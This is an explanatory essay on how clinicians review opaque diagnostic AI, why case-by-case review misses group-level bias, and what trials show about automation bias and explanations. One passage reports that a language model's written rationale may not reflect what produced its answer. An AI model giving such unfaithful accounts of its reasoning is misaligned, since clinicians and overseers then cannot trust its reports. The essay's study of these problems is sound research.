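# Reviewing AI Diagnoses That Clinicians Cannot Trace, and Finding the Bias That Review Misses

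## What the clinician is asked to check, and why one case rarely shows bias

A decision support tool is software that offers a clinician a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation for a particular patient. Hospitals use these tools to read scans, count cells on a slide and estimate which patients will deteriorate, and the newest can work through a whole case from the first complaint to a final diagnosis. A clinician usually reviews the output and decides whether to accept it, and regulation relies heavily on this review. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that the European Union's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of its use, and that the World Health Organization's principles leave the final decision to humans.

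Many of these tools run on opaque models, which means users can see what goes in and what comes out but not how the model gets from one to the other. The clinician therefore has to check the answer without seeing how it was reached. A doctor who knows the patient or can order another test will still catch some wrong answers. But bias shows only when somebody compares patients, and the clinician reviews one case at a time.

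In an imagined case, a haematologist suspects multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow, in a 61-year-old man with back pain and anaemia. The laboratory scans a smear of his marrow, and software labels every cell and reports that 8% are plasma cells. A diagnosis of myeloma requires at least 10%, by the WHO criteria that Gitau cites. The haematologist can accept the count or enter an override, a recorded decision by a clinician to reject the tool's output. She can enlarge the image and see that one cell is labelled "plasma cell" and its neighbour "precursor B-cell", but she cannot see why. She also has eleven more smears to review.

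The haematologist may not see how close the call was. Gitau, whose doctoral research is on this kind of software, gives the example of a borderline cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be a precursor B-cell. Most software shows only the likelier label, so the haematologist would just see "plasma cell".

### Opacity of training and opacity of inference

A tool can be opaque because the vendor keeps its design secret or because the user lacks the training to understand it. A hospital with a good contract and a good engineer could overcome both problems. The harder case is a model so large and complex that not even its designers can follow it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, distinguish two forms of this opacity, using definitions from Anders Søgaard.

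Training opacity exists when experts who inspect a model cannot explain how its training data produced its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Learning algorithms are extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. Even reordering the examples can produce a different model, so in practice nobody can predict the model from the data.

A model has inference opacity when experts cannot say why it turns a given input into a given output. Diagnostic models are opaque in this way because of their size. They often contain millions of weights, each tied to some feature of a text or an image, and people cannot hold enough of them in short-term memory to trace how the model gets from input to output.

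Opacity at inference is a problem for the haematologist, while opacity in training is a problem for whoever buys the tool. Suppose the vendor discloses that one training smear in twenty came from patients of African descent. The buyer cannot tell from this how often the tool will miss myeloma in such patients, because a description of the training data does not show how the finished model will behave. To find out, someone has to run the tool on such patients and count its errors.

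That counting is possible even when the model is completely opaque, because it requires only the inputs, the outputs and a trustworthy record of what the patients really had.

### Wrong answers, bad reasons and biased patterns

When the haematologist checks the count, the most obvious problem she might look for is a wrong answer, such as the software reporting 8% when the true figure is 13%. To call an answer wrong, she needs a reference standard, which is the diagnosis people treat as true when they score a tool's output. It may be a second expert's count, a biopsy, or the disease the patient turns out to have a year later.

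A clinician can often test an answer against such a standard without any insight into the model. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on a diagnostic system from Microsoft, describes a simulation from the company's research that drew on a historical case. Over several months, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. The language model GPT-5, working alone, pursued nerve disorders, ordered a string of tests and concluded that several factors were jointly responsible. Microsoft's system connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a blood test for vitamin C, which confirmed the diagnosis. A reviewer who has that test result does not need to know how either system reasoned.

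A bad reason is harder to catch, because the answer may still be right. The software might report a correct 13% because its labels happen to match the tint of one laboratory's stain, then go wrong when the laboratory changes supplier. To look for this, the clinician needs some view of how the software reached its answer. The usual substitutes are a heat map, which is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced the model's output, or a rationale, which is the reasons a language model writes out for its answer. Those reasons may differ from what produced the answer.

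An outcome is biased when errors or care differ systematically between patient groups in ways that their medical needs do not justify. If a disease is twice as common in one group, a good tool will flag twice as large a share of that group, and that difference alone does not show bias. *Fairness or Fallacy?* (Mudassir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on bias in disease detection, includes examples of both unequal errors and unequal care. Some imaging models detect tumours more accurately on lighter skin than on darker skin. When decision support was used for sepsis in COVID-19 patients, poorer patients received fewer medications and tests.

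Making a model transparent would mostly not help clinicians detect bias, though discussions of opacity often treat bias and bad reasoning as one problem. Hatherley and colleagues describe what Maya Krishnan calls the antidiscrimination problem: clinicians who cannot understand the reasoning behind an output cannot detect whether algorithmic bias or spurious reasoning has compromised it. That is true, but it wrongly implies that transparency would solve both problems. Suppose the haematologist could read every step by which the software labelled a cell. Each step might be sensible. The software weighs the shape of the nucleus, its position and the colour of the surrounding material, and these features separate the cells less well in some patients than in others. She would find sound reasoning behind this patient's count of 8%, but she could not learn from it that counts come out too low more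 often in one group.

One case can occasionally show bias, because some medical formulas contain an explicit term for race. Mudassir and colleagues mention the race-based corrections to estimates of kidney filtration and lung function, which continue to affect clinical decisions. Anyone who reads such a formula for a single patient can see the term, but learns only that the formula treats groups differently. Finding out whether its errors fall more heavily on one group still requires counting errors across many patients.

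### An invented hospital

The following example shows how much a clinician can miss in this way. The hospital is invented, and the figures are round so that the reader can check them by hand.

The hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and uses a decision support tool to check all of them for one disease. In each group, 10% have the disease. The tool's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 90% in group A and 75% in group B, so it misses 10% of cases in group A and 25% in group B. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, is 90% in both groups.

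| | Group A | Group B | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients a year | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| With the disease | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With the disease, flagged | 720 | 150 | 870 |
| With the disease, missed | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Without the disease, flagged (false alarms) | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Without the disease, unflagged | 6,480 | 1,620 | 8,100 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
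| Accuracy | 90% | 88.5% | 89.7% |

A patient with the disease is two and a half times as likely to go home undiagnosed in group B as in group A. The disease is equally common in both groups, so medical need does not explain the gap in sensitivity, and this is a biased outcome under the definition above.

The figure that a hospital board is likeliest to see is accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly. It is 90% for group A and 88.5% for group B, so that a gap of 15 points in sensitivity looks like a gap of 1.5 points. The reason is in the formula:

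accuracy = (share with the disease × sensitivity) + (share without it × specificity)

Only one patient in ten has the disease, so a 15-point difference in sensitivity changes accuracy by only 1.5 points (0.10 × 15). If the disease were rarer, the change would be even smaller. Accuracy is a poor guide here even without comparing groups, because a program that never flagged anybody would be right for 90% of this hospital's patients, slightly better than the tool's 89.7%.

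Gitau finds the same weakness in counting marrow cells. Plasma cells may make up only 1% to 15% of a smear, so a model can score well overall by labelling the other cells correctly while doing badly on the few that decide the diagnosis. Measuring sensitivity only partly fixes this, because sensitivity is also an average. A model may recognise typical plasma cells but fail on the plasmablastic variants, which are most common in high-grade disease, and its overall sensitivity will not show this.

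If 50 clinicians share the 10,000 patients evenly, each sees 200 a year, 40 of them from group B. Four of those 40 have the disease, and the tool misses one. The clinician also sees 16 diseased patients from group A, of whom the tool misses one or two. If she counted the misses, the raw totals would wrongly suggest that the tool does worse in group A. To see the gap, she would have to divide each count by the number of diseased patients in that group, and with only four from group B in a year, it would hardly show even then.

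One clinician's four diseased group B patients are too few to show reliably whether the tool performs worse in that group. If each miss is independent of the others, a tool with a sensitivity of 75% has a 32% chance (0.75 to the fourth power) of detecting the disease in all four. About 16 of the 50 clinicians would therefore see no misses in group B during the year and might reasonably report that they had noticed no problem. If the tool were as good in group B as in group A, the probability of at least one miss among four patients would still be 34%, and about 17 clinicians would see at least one.

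The clinician does not learn of every miss, although the reasoning so far assumes that she does. When the tool flags a patient, further tests expose a false alarm within days. A patient who is not flagged goes home. If he has the disease, he may return eight months later with worse symptoms, go to another hospital, or die of something that nobody connects with the earlier visit. Each clinician in the invented hospital will see about 18 false alarms a year and hear about most of them. The two or three missed cases are among the 165 or so patients whom the tool did not flag, and she gets no feedback on those patients. The feedback she does get concerns false alarms, which occur at the same rate in both groups, 10% of healthy patients.

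Reading the group B cases with more care is unlikely to make up for this. Of the 1,670 group B patients without a flag, 1,620 are free of the disease, so she is right 97% of the time if she accepts "no disease". For group A the figure is just under 99%. In either group, it is sensible to accept when the notes show nothing unusual. She and her 49 colleagues can make a defensible decision about every one of their patients, and the hospital will still have missed a quarter of the diseased patients in group B by the end of the year.

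Pooling the records makes the difference between groups visible. A group test, which measures a tool's errors separately for each patient group, would find 50 misses among 200 diseased patients in group B, where a tool with group A's sensitivity would miss about 20. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. In a swap test, someone runs the same case again with one patient detail changed, such as race or sex, and compares the outputs. This provides a comparison that the clinician doesn't have when reviewing a single patient, but it can reveal only the effect of the changed detail. If the invented tool misses group B patients because the disease looks different in their scans, and it never receives their group as an input, changing the group in the record will not change its output.

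### When the recorded diagnosis carries the bias

The group test above requires knowing that 200 patients in group B had the disease. In a real hospital, that number comes from the reference standard, which usually comes from clinicians.

Gitau argues that ground truth is less solid than the word "truth" suggests. Experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells often enough to change a diagnosis. If one expert labels the training images, the model learns that expert's judgments. If several vote, the majority label doesn't show that the cell was borderline. A reported accuracy of 94% then means that the model agreed with a particular group of experts 94% of the time. That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean the model was right about 94% of patients. This disagreement doesn't necessarily harm one group of patients more than another, but it becomes a source of hidden bias when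 the experts, or the institutions that made the record, erred more often about one group.

Mudassir and colleagues recount a documented case from the United States in which a risk prediction algorithm used the cost of patients' health care as a stand-in for how much care they needed, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. At similar risk scores, Black patients with complex needs were often sicker than White patients. If a health system spends less on one group for the same degree of illness, its cost records understate that group's illness, and even an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will reproduce the understatement. Checking the scores against costs would not have revealed the problem, which came to light only when somebody compared the scores with how sick the patients were.

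That algorithm scored need rather than diagnosing disease, but diagnostic tools have the same weakness. Mudassir and colleagues also report that implicit bias delays the diagnosis of melanoma in dark-skinned patients. Until the melanoma is diagnosed, the patient's record shows no melanoma, so a tool that misses it is scored as correct.

Suppose that doctors at the invented hospital never diagnosed 40 of the 200 diseased patients in group B, and that the tool, which learned from records like theirs, misses the same 40 and ten others. An auditor who relies on the record finds 160 diseased patients in group B, of whom the tool flagged 150. The measured sensitivity is 94%, against 90% in group A, so the tool appears to favour group B.

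The problem comes from the overlap between the doctors' misses and the tool's. If the tool's misses had instead fallen evenly on diagnosed and undiagnosed patients, it would have flagged 120 of the 160 in the record, and the audit would still have shown 75%. It would also have flagged 30 of the 40 patients the doctors overlooked, and the auditor would have counted those 30 correct diagnoses as false alarms. The amount of overlap will vary with the disease and the tool, but a tool trained on clinicians' records can easily learn their blind spots. The clinician who reviews a single case may share them too. If she was taught to recognise melanoma from pictures of pale skin, she is likely to make the same mistakes as the tool and so agree with it when it is wrong.

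### Reviewing a tool that is the better diagnostician

By late 2026, reviewers can no longer safely assume that they know more than the software, which makes review harder.

The clearest evidence is the Microsoft study that contained the scurvy case, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its test comes from an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A separate language model holds the case file and releases a finding only on request. The person or AI being tested must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. This is closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam because, as Dominic King of Microsoft says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, patients do not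 arrive with a neat summary.

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator has one language model play five doctors. According to 凤凰网, one role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks up to three tests a round, and another looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check the work. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

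These simulations did not measure patient outcomes. The physicians also worked alone, with no specialist team to consult. That makes the comparison unfair to medicine as a whole, but less unfair as a picture of review, because the person who must accept or reject an output overnight is often a single doctor with a search engine. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases.

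A reviewer who disagrees with a strong tool is probably wrong, though she would probably be right if the tool were weak. If the tool is right in 83% of cases and the physician in 36%, and we assume for simplicity that their errors are independent, then only the tool is right in 53% of cases and only the physician in 6%, a ratio of more than eight to one. On the emergency cases the ratio is between four and five to one. If the physician overrode the tool at every disagreement, the final diagnoses would be only as accurate as her own, and if she never overrode it, her review would add nothing to the tool's 83%.

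Between those extremes, the reviewer can still do useful work, because checking a diagnosis is often easier than finding it. Few doctors would have thought of scurvy, but any of them can read a vitamin C result. But not every diagnosis has such a decisive test, and to choose a test the reviewer needs to know which other diseases are possible. Language models are less dependable at listing these alternatives. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who found high accuracy on the final diagnosis but poorer performance on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms.

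A tool with a high average score can still be biased. An overall score of 83% could mean 83% for every group of patients, or 86% for four fifths of patients and 71% for the rest. A doctor who is right about 36% of such cases is unlikely to notice the difference from her own disagreements with the tool.

She may also stop disagreeing with the tool because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. Gitau considers this bias most dangerous where the work is demanding, time is short and the system seems authoritative. A tool gains that authority from a record of outperforming doctors. One countermeasure is commit-first review, in which the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the tool's. This preserves an independent opinion to compare with the output, but that opinion is only as good as the clinician's skill, which Gitau expects to fade. Pathologists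 who leave routine smears to software will examine fewer cells themselves, and may lose the skill they need to notice when the software has miscounted.

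## How often clinicians catch a wrong or biased output

Researchers study automation bias by giving clinicians vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients whose diagnoses the researchers already know. Each vignette comes with a tool's output, and some outputs are deliberately wrong. In most experiments the errors follow no pattern, so they test how clinicians handle random error. In a few, the errors affect one kind of patient and always go in the same direction, which tests how clinicians handle systematic bias.

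### Models built to be biased

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an early direct test of biased models in *JAMA* in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath that often has more than one cause, and judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each a cause. According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, clinicians read two vignettes without an AI tool, then six with one, and a last one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

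The predictions were ordinary in three of the six vignettes with a tool and biased in the other three. The trial's registration, reproduced on the trial-tracking site Syfrah, lists three biased versions of the model. One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third rated COPD as highly likely whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these versions, and its predictions for the other two diseases were ordinary.

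Working alone, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. Ordinary AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports the resulting accuracy as 61.7%.

About half the clinicians also saw a heat map whenever the tool scored a disease above 50 out of 100. The researchers expected the maps to reveal the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, about two points less than without the maps. That difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes an X-ray from a patient without pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though the heat map highlighted the bones, where the model had detected signs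 of age, and not the lungs.

Most of the loss was in specificity, according to MDedge. The clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have, as expected, because all three versions were built to overdiagnose. The tool in the invented hospital instead fails to flag diseased patients in group B. A clinician can check an unjustified "pneumonia: likely" against the notes, but a missing flag gives her no claim to check. She may therefore catch even fewer errors of this kind, though Jabbour's trial did not test this.

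The trial also measured only whether each diagnosis was right. A clinician may have rejected a false pneumonia score because the lungs looked clear, without knowing that the tool treated everyone over 80 the same way. Each clinician saw only three biased vignettes and so had little chance of noticing the pattern. Many would not have been looking for it either, because two thirds of participants did not know that patient demographics could bias such models, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

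### Wrong outputs with no pattern

If a consistent pattern helped clinicians spot a tool's errors, they should do better with a biased tool than with one that errs at random. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, allows a rough comparison. In it, 259 clinicians saw a selection from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, and this time the model made its own ordinary mistakes. On the conditions where its predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the tool and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction.

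The 12-point fall from random error is close to the 11.3-point fall from built-in bias. The match may be partly chance, because one study scored treatment and the other diagnosis, and the 2025 figures cover only conditions that a filter had flagged as risky. Still, the two results don't suggest that clinicians find systematic errors easier to resist than random ones.

The 2025 study also tested hiding predictions that were likely to be wrong and telling the clinician instead that the model "defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without the tool, and the effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. They had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the disease was present, yet some seem to have read it as a hint that the disease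 was absent. This is a bad tradeoff for respiratory failure, since Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment. Their filter also relied on information no hospital will have, because it used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide.

These tools gave scores, whereas a language model presents arguments in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by such arguments. The trial included 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual reference works. Half the physicians received sound recommendations, while the other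 half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The errors were unrelated to any patient group, so this was a test of random error.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diseases, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

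These averages probably understate the effect of a flawed recommendation. If they cover all six vignettes, and both groups did equally well on the three without flawed advice, the 14.4-point gap in leading diagnoses came entirely from the other three, where it must have been about 29 points. Consultation was also voluntary, and only about 70% of the participants used ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

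The trial does not establish whether this is automation bias, because wrong information from any source, such as a mislabelled blood result or a mistaken handover, might have had the same effect. To isolate the influence of AI, the researchers would have needed another group who received the same errors presented as, for example, a colleague's opinion. The trial also had no group that worked without advice. The 84.9% is therefore the score of doctors with good advice, and the trial cannot show how far flawed advice pulled the others below their own unaided level.

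The objection is sound about the cause, but for a hospital, the patient has the wrong diagnosis either way. A tool can also repeat one error to every clinician in the building, which a mistaken colleague rarely does. The objection does matter when choosing a remedy. If doctors are simply responding to wrong information, a course on the weaknesses of AI may do little, and these doctors had taken one. Medical knowledge seems to give more protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in dermatology experiments led by Orson Xu, wrong but fluent explanations had a much weaker effect on people with clinical training, though the effect did not disappear. Qazi's group has since tested warnings on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

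### Why agreement with a wrong tool overstates automation bias

Counting how often clinicians agree with a tool when it is wrong is a misleading way to measure automation bias, as a trial in lung pathology shows. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases twice, once with the researchers' tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. With the tool, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per case fell by 18.3%.

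The tool's wrong diagnoses were random errors rather than planted bias. By one count, pathologists saw a wrong diagnosis in 120 observations, and their final diagnosis matched it in 93 (78%). That figure would overstate automation bias if read alone, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong when reading the case unaided. Some slides are hard for everybody, and a pathologist who mistakes a metastasis for a primary tumour when working alone will probably do so again when the tool displays the same diagnosis.

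That leaves 12 of the 120 observations (10%) in which a pathologist was right without the tool and wrong with it. This lower figure can also mislead, because a tool can only cost a pathologist a correct diagnosis she would otherwise have made. At most 39 of the observations could have been correct without the tool: the 12 that went wrong and the 27 that did not match the display. So at least 31% of the correct diagnoses (12 of 39) were lost when the display was wrong. Some of the 12 might have changed even without a tool, since pathologists do not always give the same diagnosis a month later.

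Whether the review protects patients depends on how often reviewers avoided the tool's error, regardless of who was wrong first. They avoided it in 27 of 120 observations (23%), and some of those 27 may still have ended in a wrong diagnosis.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI tool's estimate in view. The tool's wrong estimates were again its ordinary errors. The researchers counted automation bias only when an expert replaced a correct first estimate with the tool's wrong one. The rate was about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in the earlier studies they cite from other medical specialties.

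Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could also see how far the experts moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice they receive, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). If an expert first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees the tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, her weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, but general practitioners in an earlier study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment moved 54% of the way. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the tool's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

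Moving halfway towards advice is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement. It becomes a problem when the expert moves just as far towards a bad estimate as towards a good one. Under time pressure, experts relied more on the tool and made larger errors, though they did not give up correct answers more often. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

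### A false difference between two groups of patients

In all of the studies so far, participants judged single patients and got no feedback on the outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians, who treated a series of patients and learned each outcome immediately. Even with this feedback, the physicians did not recognise that a tool was wrong about a group of patients.

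The physicians had to treat 60 patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, using a drug still in development. An AI system had supposedly sorted the patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to the drug and 30 who were less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were systematically wrong, because the two groups did not differ in their sensitivity to the drug. In the experiment with an effective drug, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the experiment with an ineffective drug, 70% recovered with or without it.

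Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug (105 physicians): share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Worthless drug (118 physicians): share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
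| Worthless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the label could seem correct simply because physicians treated more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive". They treated 89% of these patients, so about 65% of the group would have recovered (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%). They treated 56% of the others, of whom about 48% would have recovered. An auditor comparing recovery rates would find a 17-point gap in the direction the tool had predicted, and might conclude that the tool was right. The gap disappears only if the auditor separates treated from untreated patients within each group.

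This cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicians also rated the worthless drug 20 points higher for the patients the tool had favoured, even though the expected recovery rate with that drug was 70% in both groups. They had seen about 16 patients in the favoured group take the drug and recover, compared with about 8 in the other group, and seem to have counted these successes without considering how many patients recovered untreated. Physicians who gave the drug to a group more often also tended to rate it as more effective for that group.

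In the effective-drug experiment, the researchers also asked the physicians how reliable they thought the classification was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer detectably affected how strongly the label influenced their treatment decisions. A hospital may therefore gain little by picking reviewers who describe themselves as sceptics.

The experiments were artificial because participants had only the label and the outcomes, while doctors in practice can also check a label against symptoms, test results and years of experience. As in the ChatGPT trial, nobody received the same labels from a human expert, so the effect may not be specific to AI. In one way the task was easier than it would be in a hospital, because every physician saw 30 patients from each group and learned every outcome within seconds.

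### Whether clinician and tool together narrow the gap

A tool that works equally well for every group might reduce the inequalities doctors bring to their work. Two experiments tested this with tools that no one had deliberately biased.

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians to name up to four possible diagnoses for images from a set of 364, covering 46 skin diseases. Without help, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary care physicians 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from a tool built to perform evenly across skin tones improved accuracy by more than a third in both groups, but they widened the gap between light and dark skin among the primary care physicians.

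The tool is old now, but the result still matters to anyone who plans to check a tool for bias one patient group at a time. Testing this tool alone on each group would have found little wrong, because the inequality appeared only when doctors used it. One plausible reason is that a suggestion helps most when the doctor can recognise it as right. A primary care physician who has seen a rash mainly on pale skin will see that the correct suggestion fits a pale patient, but may pass over it for a dark-skinned one. Evidence on how doctors' own accuracy varies with skin tone is still thin. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched two medical databases in June 2026 and included only 16 studies that made this comparison.

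Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found a different result for chest pain. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, they showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four questions on triage, risk and treatment, consulted GPT-4, and could then change their answers. The researchers had queried the model repeatedly with and without demographic details, and its suggestions did not vary with the patient's race or sex.

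Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap was 16 points before the advice and 15 points after it. An earlier study with the same videos found a gap in the opposite direction. Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching. They conclude that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias.

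That conclusion depends partly on how one measures the gap. The physicians' wrong answers fell from 53% to 35% for the white man and from 37% to 20% for the Black woman. The difference between the two patients barely changed, from 16 to 15 percentage points, but the ratio grew from 1.4 to 1.75. Neither measure is right in every case, so a hospital should choose one before it looks at the results. With 25 physicians on each side and a single patient story, the trial could also easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

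The two results are compatible. Even-handed advice left the gap about the same when doctors followed it equally for both patients, as they seem to have done with chest pain. The gap can widen even with a fair tool if doctors follow its advice unequally, as the primary care physicians in the skin study may have done. Neither experiment shows what happens when both the tool and the doctors are biased.

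### Rejecting correct outputs

Reviewers can also fail by overriding a tool that is right. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the term algorithmic aversion for cases where physicians rank a model's correct answer low. Three physicians ranked three models' answers on 315 cases and put the strongest model, OpenAI's o3 with access to outside tools, last in 60 of them (19%).

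That is an upper limit on how often they rejected a correct answer from this model. The true figure must be lower, because some of the 60 answers were presumably wrong and because the ranking was compulsory, so one model had to come last even when all three were correct. Counting low ranks overstates aversion for much the same reason that counting agreement overstates automation bias. Neither count shows what the physician would have done with that one output in front of her.

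The ChatGPT trial in Pakistan gives a lower ceiling on how often physicians reject sound advice. Among physicians who were offered such advice on every vignette, the leading diagnosis was wrong in 9.5% of cases. Some never opened the advice, so rejection was rarer than that. Indirect evidence suggests that physicians elsewhere can lose more accuracy by making too little use of good advice. Goh and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model alone did better than they did.

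How much over-rejection matters depends on how good the tool is. If the reviewer either accepts the output or replaces it with her own diagnosis, then:

final accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

Here *a* is the tool's accuracy, *r* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong diagnosis, and *c* is the share of its wrong outputs that she replaces with the right one. If a tool is right in 83% of cases, as Microsoft's system was on its difficult cases, a reviewer who replaces 10% of the correct outputs with wrong diagnoses lowers accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. To make up for this, she must correct 49% of the tool's errors. If the tool is right in only 60% of cases, a reviewer who rejects correct outputs at the same 10% rate needs to correct only 15% of the errors.

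Few of the reviewers in these experiments came near 49%. The lung pathologists avoided the tool's error in 23% of observations. If a reviewer corrected errors at that rate with the 83% tool, she would have to reject fewer than 5% of its correct outputs for her review to do more good than harm.

Overrides can also create a gap between groups that is absent from the tool's outputs. Suppose a tool at the invented hospital has a sensitivity of 90% in both groups, and clinicians wrongly dismiss 5% of its correct flags in group A but 15% in group B, perhaps because they are quicker to attribute group B's symptoms to something else. If clinicians add no diagnoses of their own, the combined sensitivity of tool and clinician is 85.5% in group A and 76.5% in group B. A group test on the tool's outputs would miss this gap, so the hospital would have to run the same test on the final diagnoses.

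## What an explanation can and cannot show a reviewer

Some decision support tools give the clinician an explanation along with the diagnosis. For an opaque model, this explanation is usually post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure constructs it after the model produces its output. Common forms are heat maps, similar past cases, feature scores and written rationales. Each form leaves out different information, depending on how the software makes it.

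### How software makes the four forms

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced three of these forms for the same skin photographs. They made the heat maps with Grad-CAM, a popular method. An image model processes a picture in many layers, and a late layer holds a coarse grid of numbers for each visual pattern the model has learned to detect. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the chosen diagnosis would change if each pattern were slightly stronger. It weights the grids by those amounts, adds them and stretches the result over the photograph.

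A heat map marks a region of an image but doesn't show which feature of that region mattered. A bright patch at the edge of a mole could reflect an irregular border, a colour, or a doctor's pen mark. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who objects that such maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". They also cite a study in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. In Jabbour's trial, heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions.

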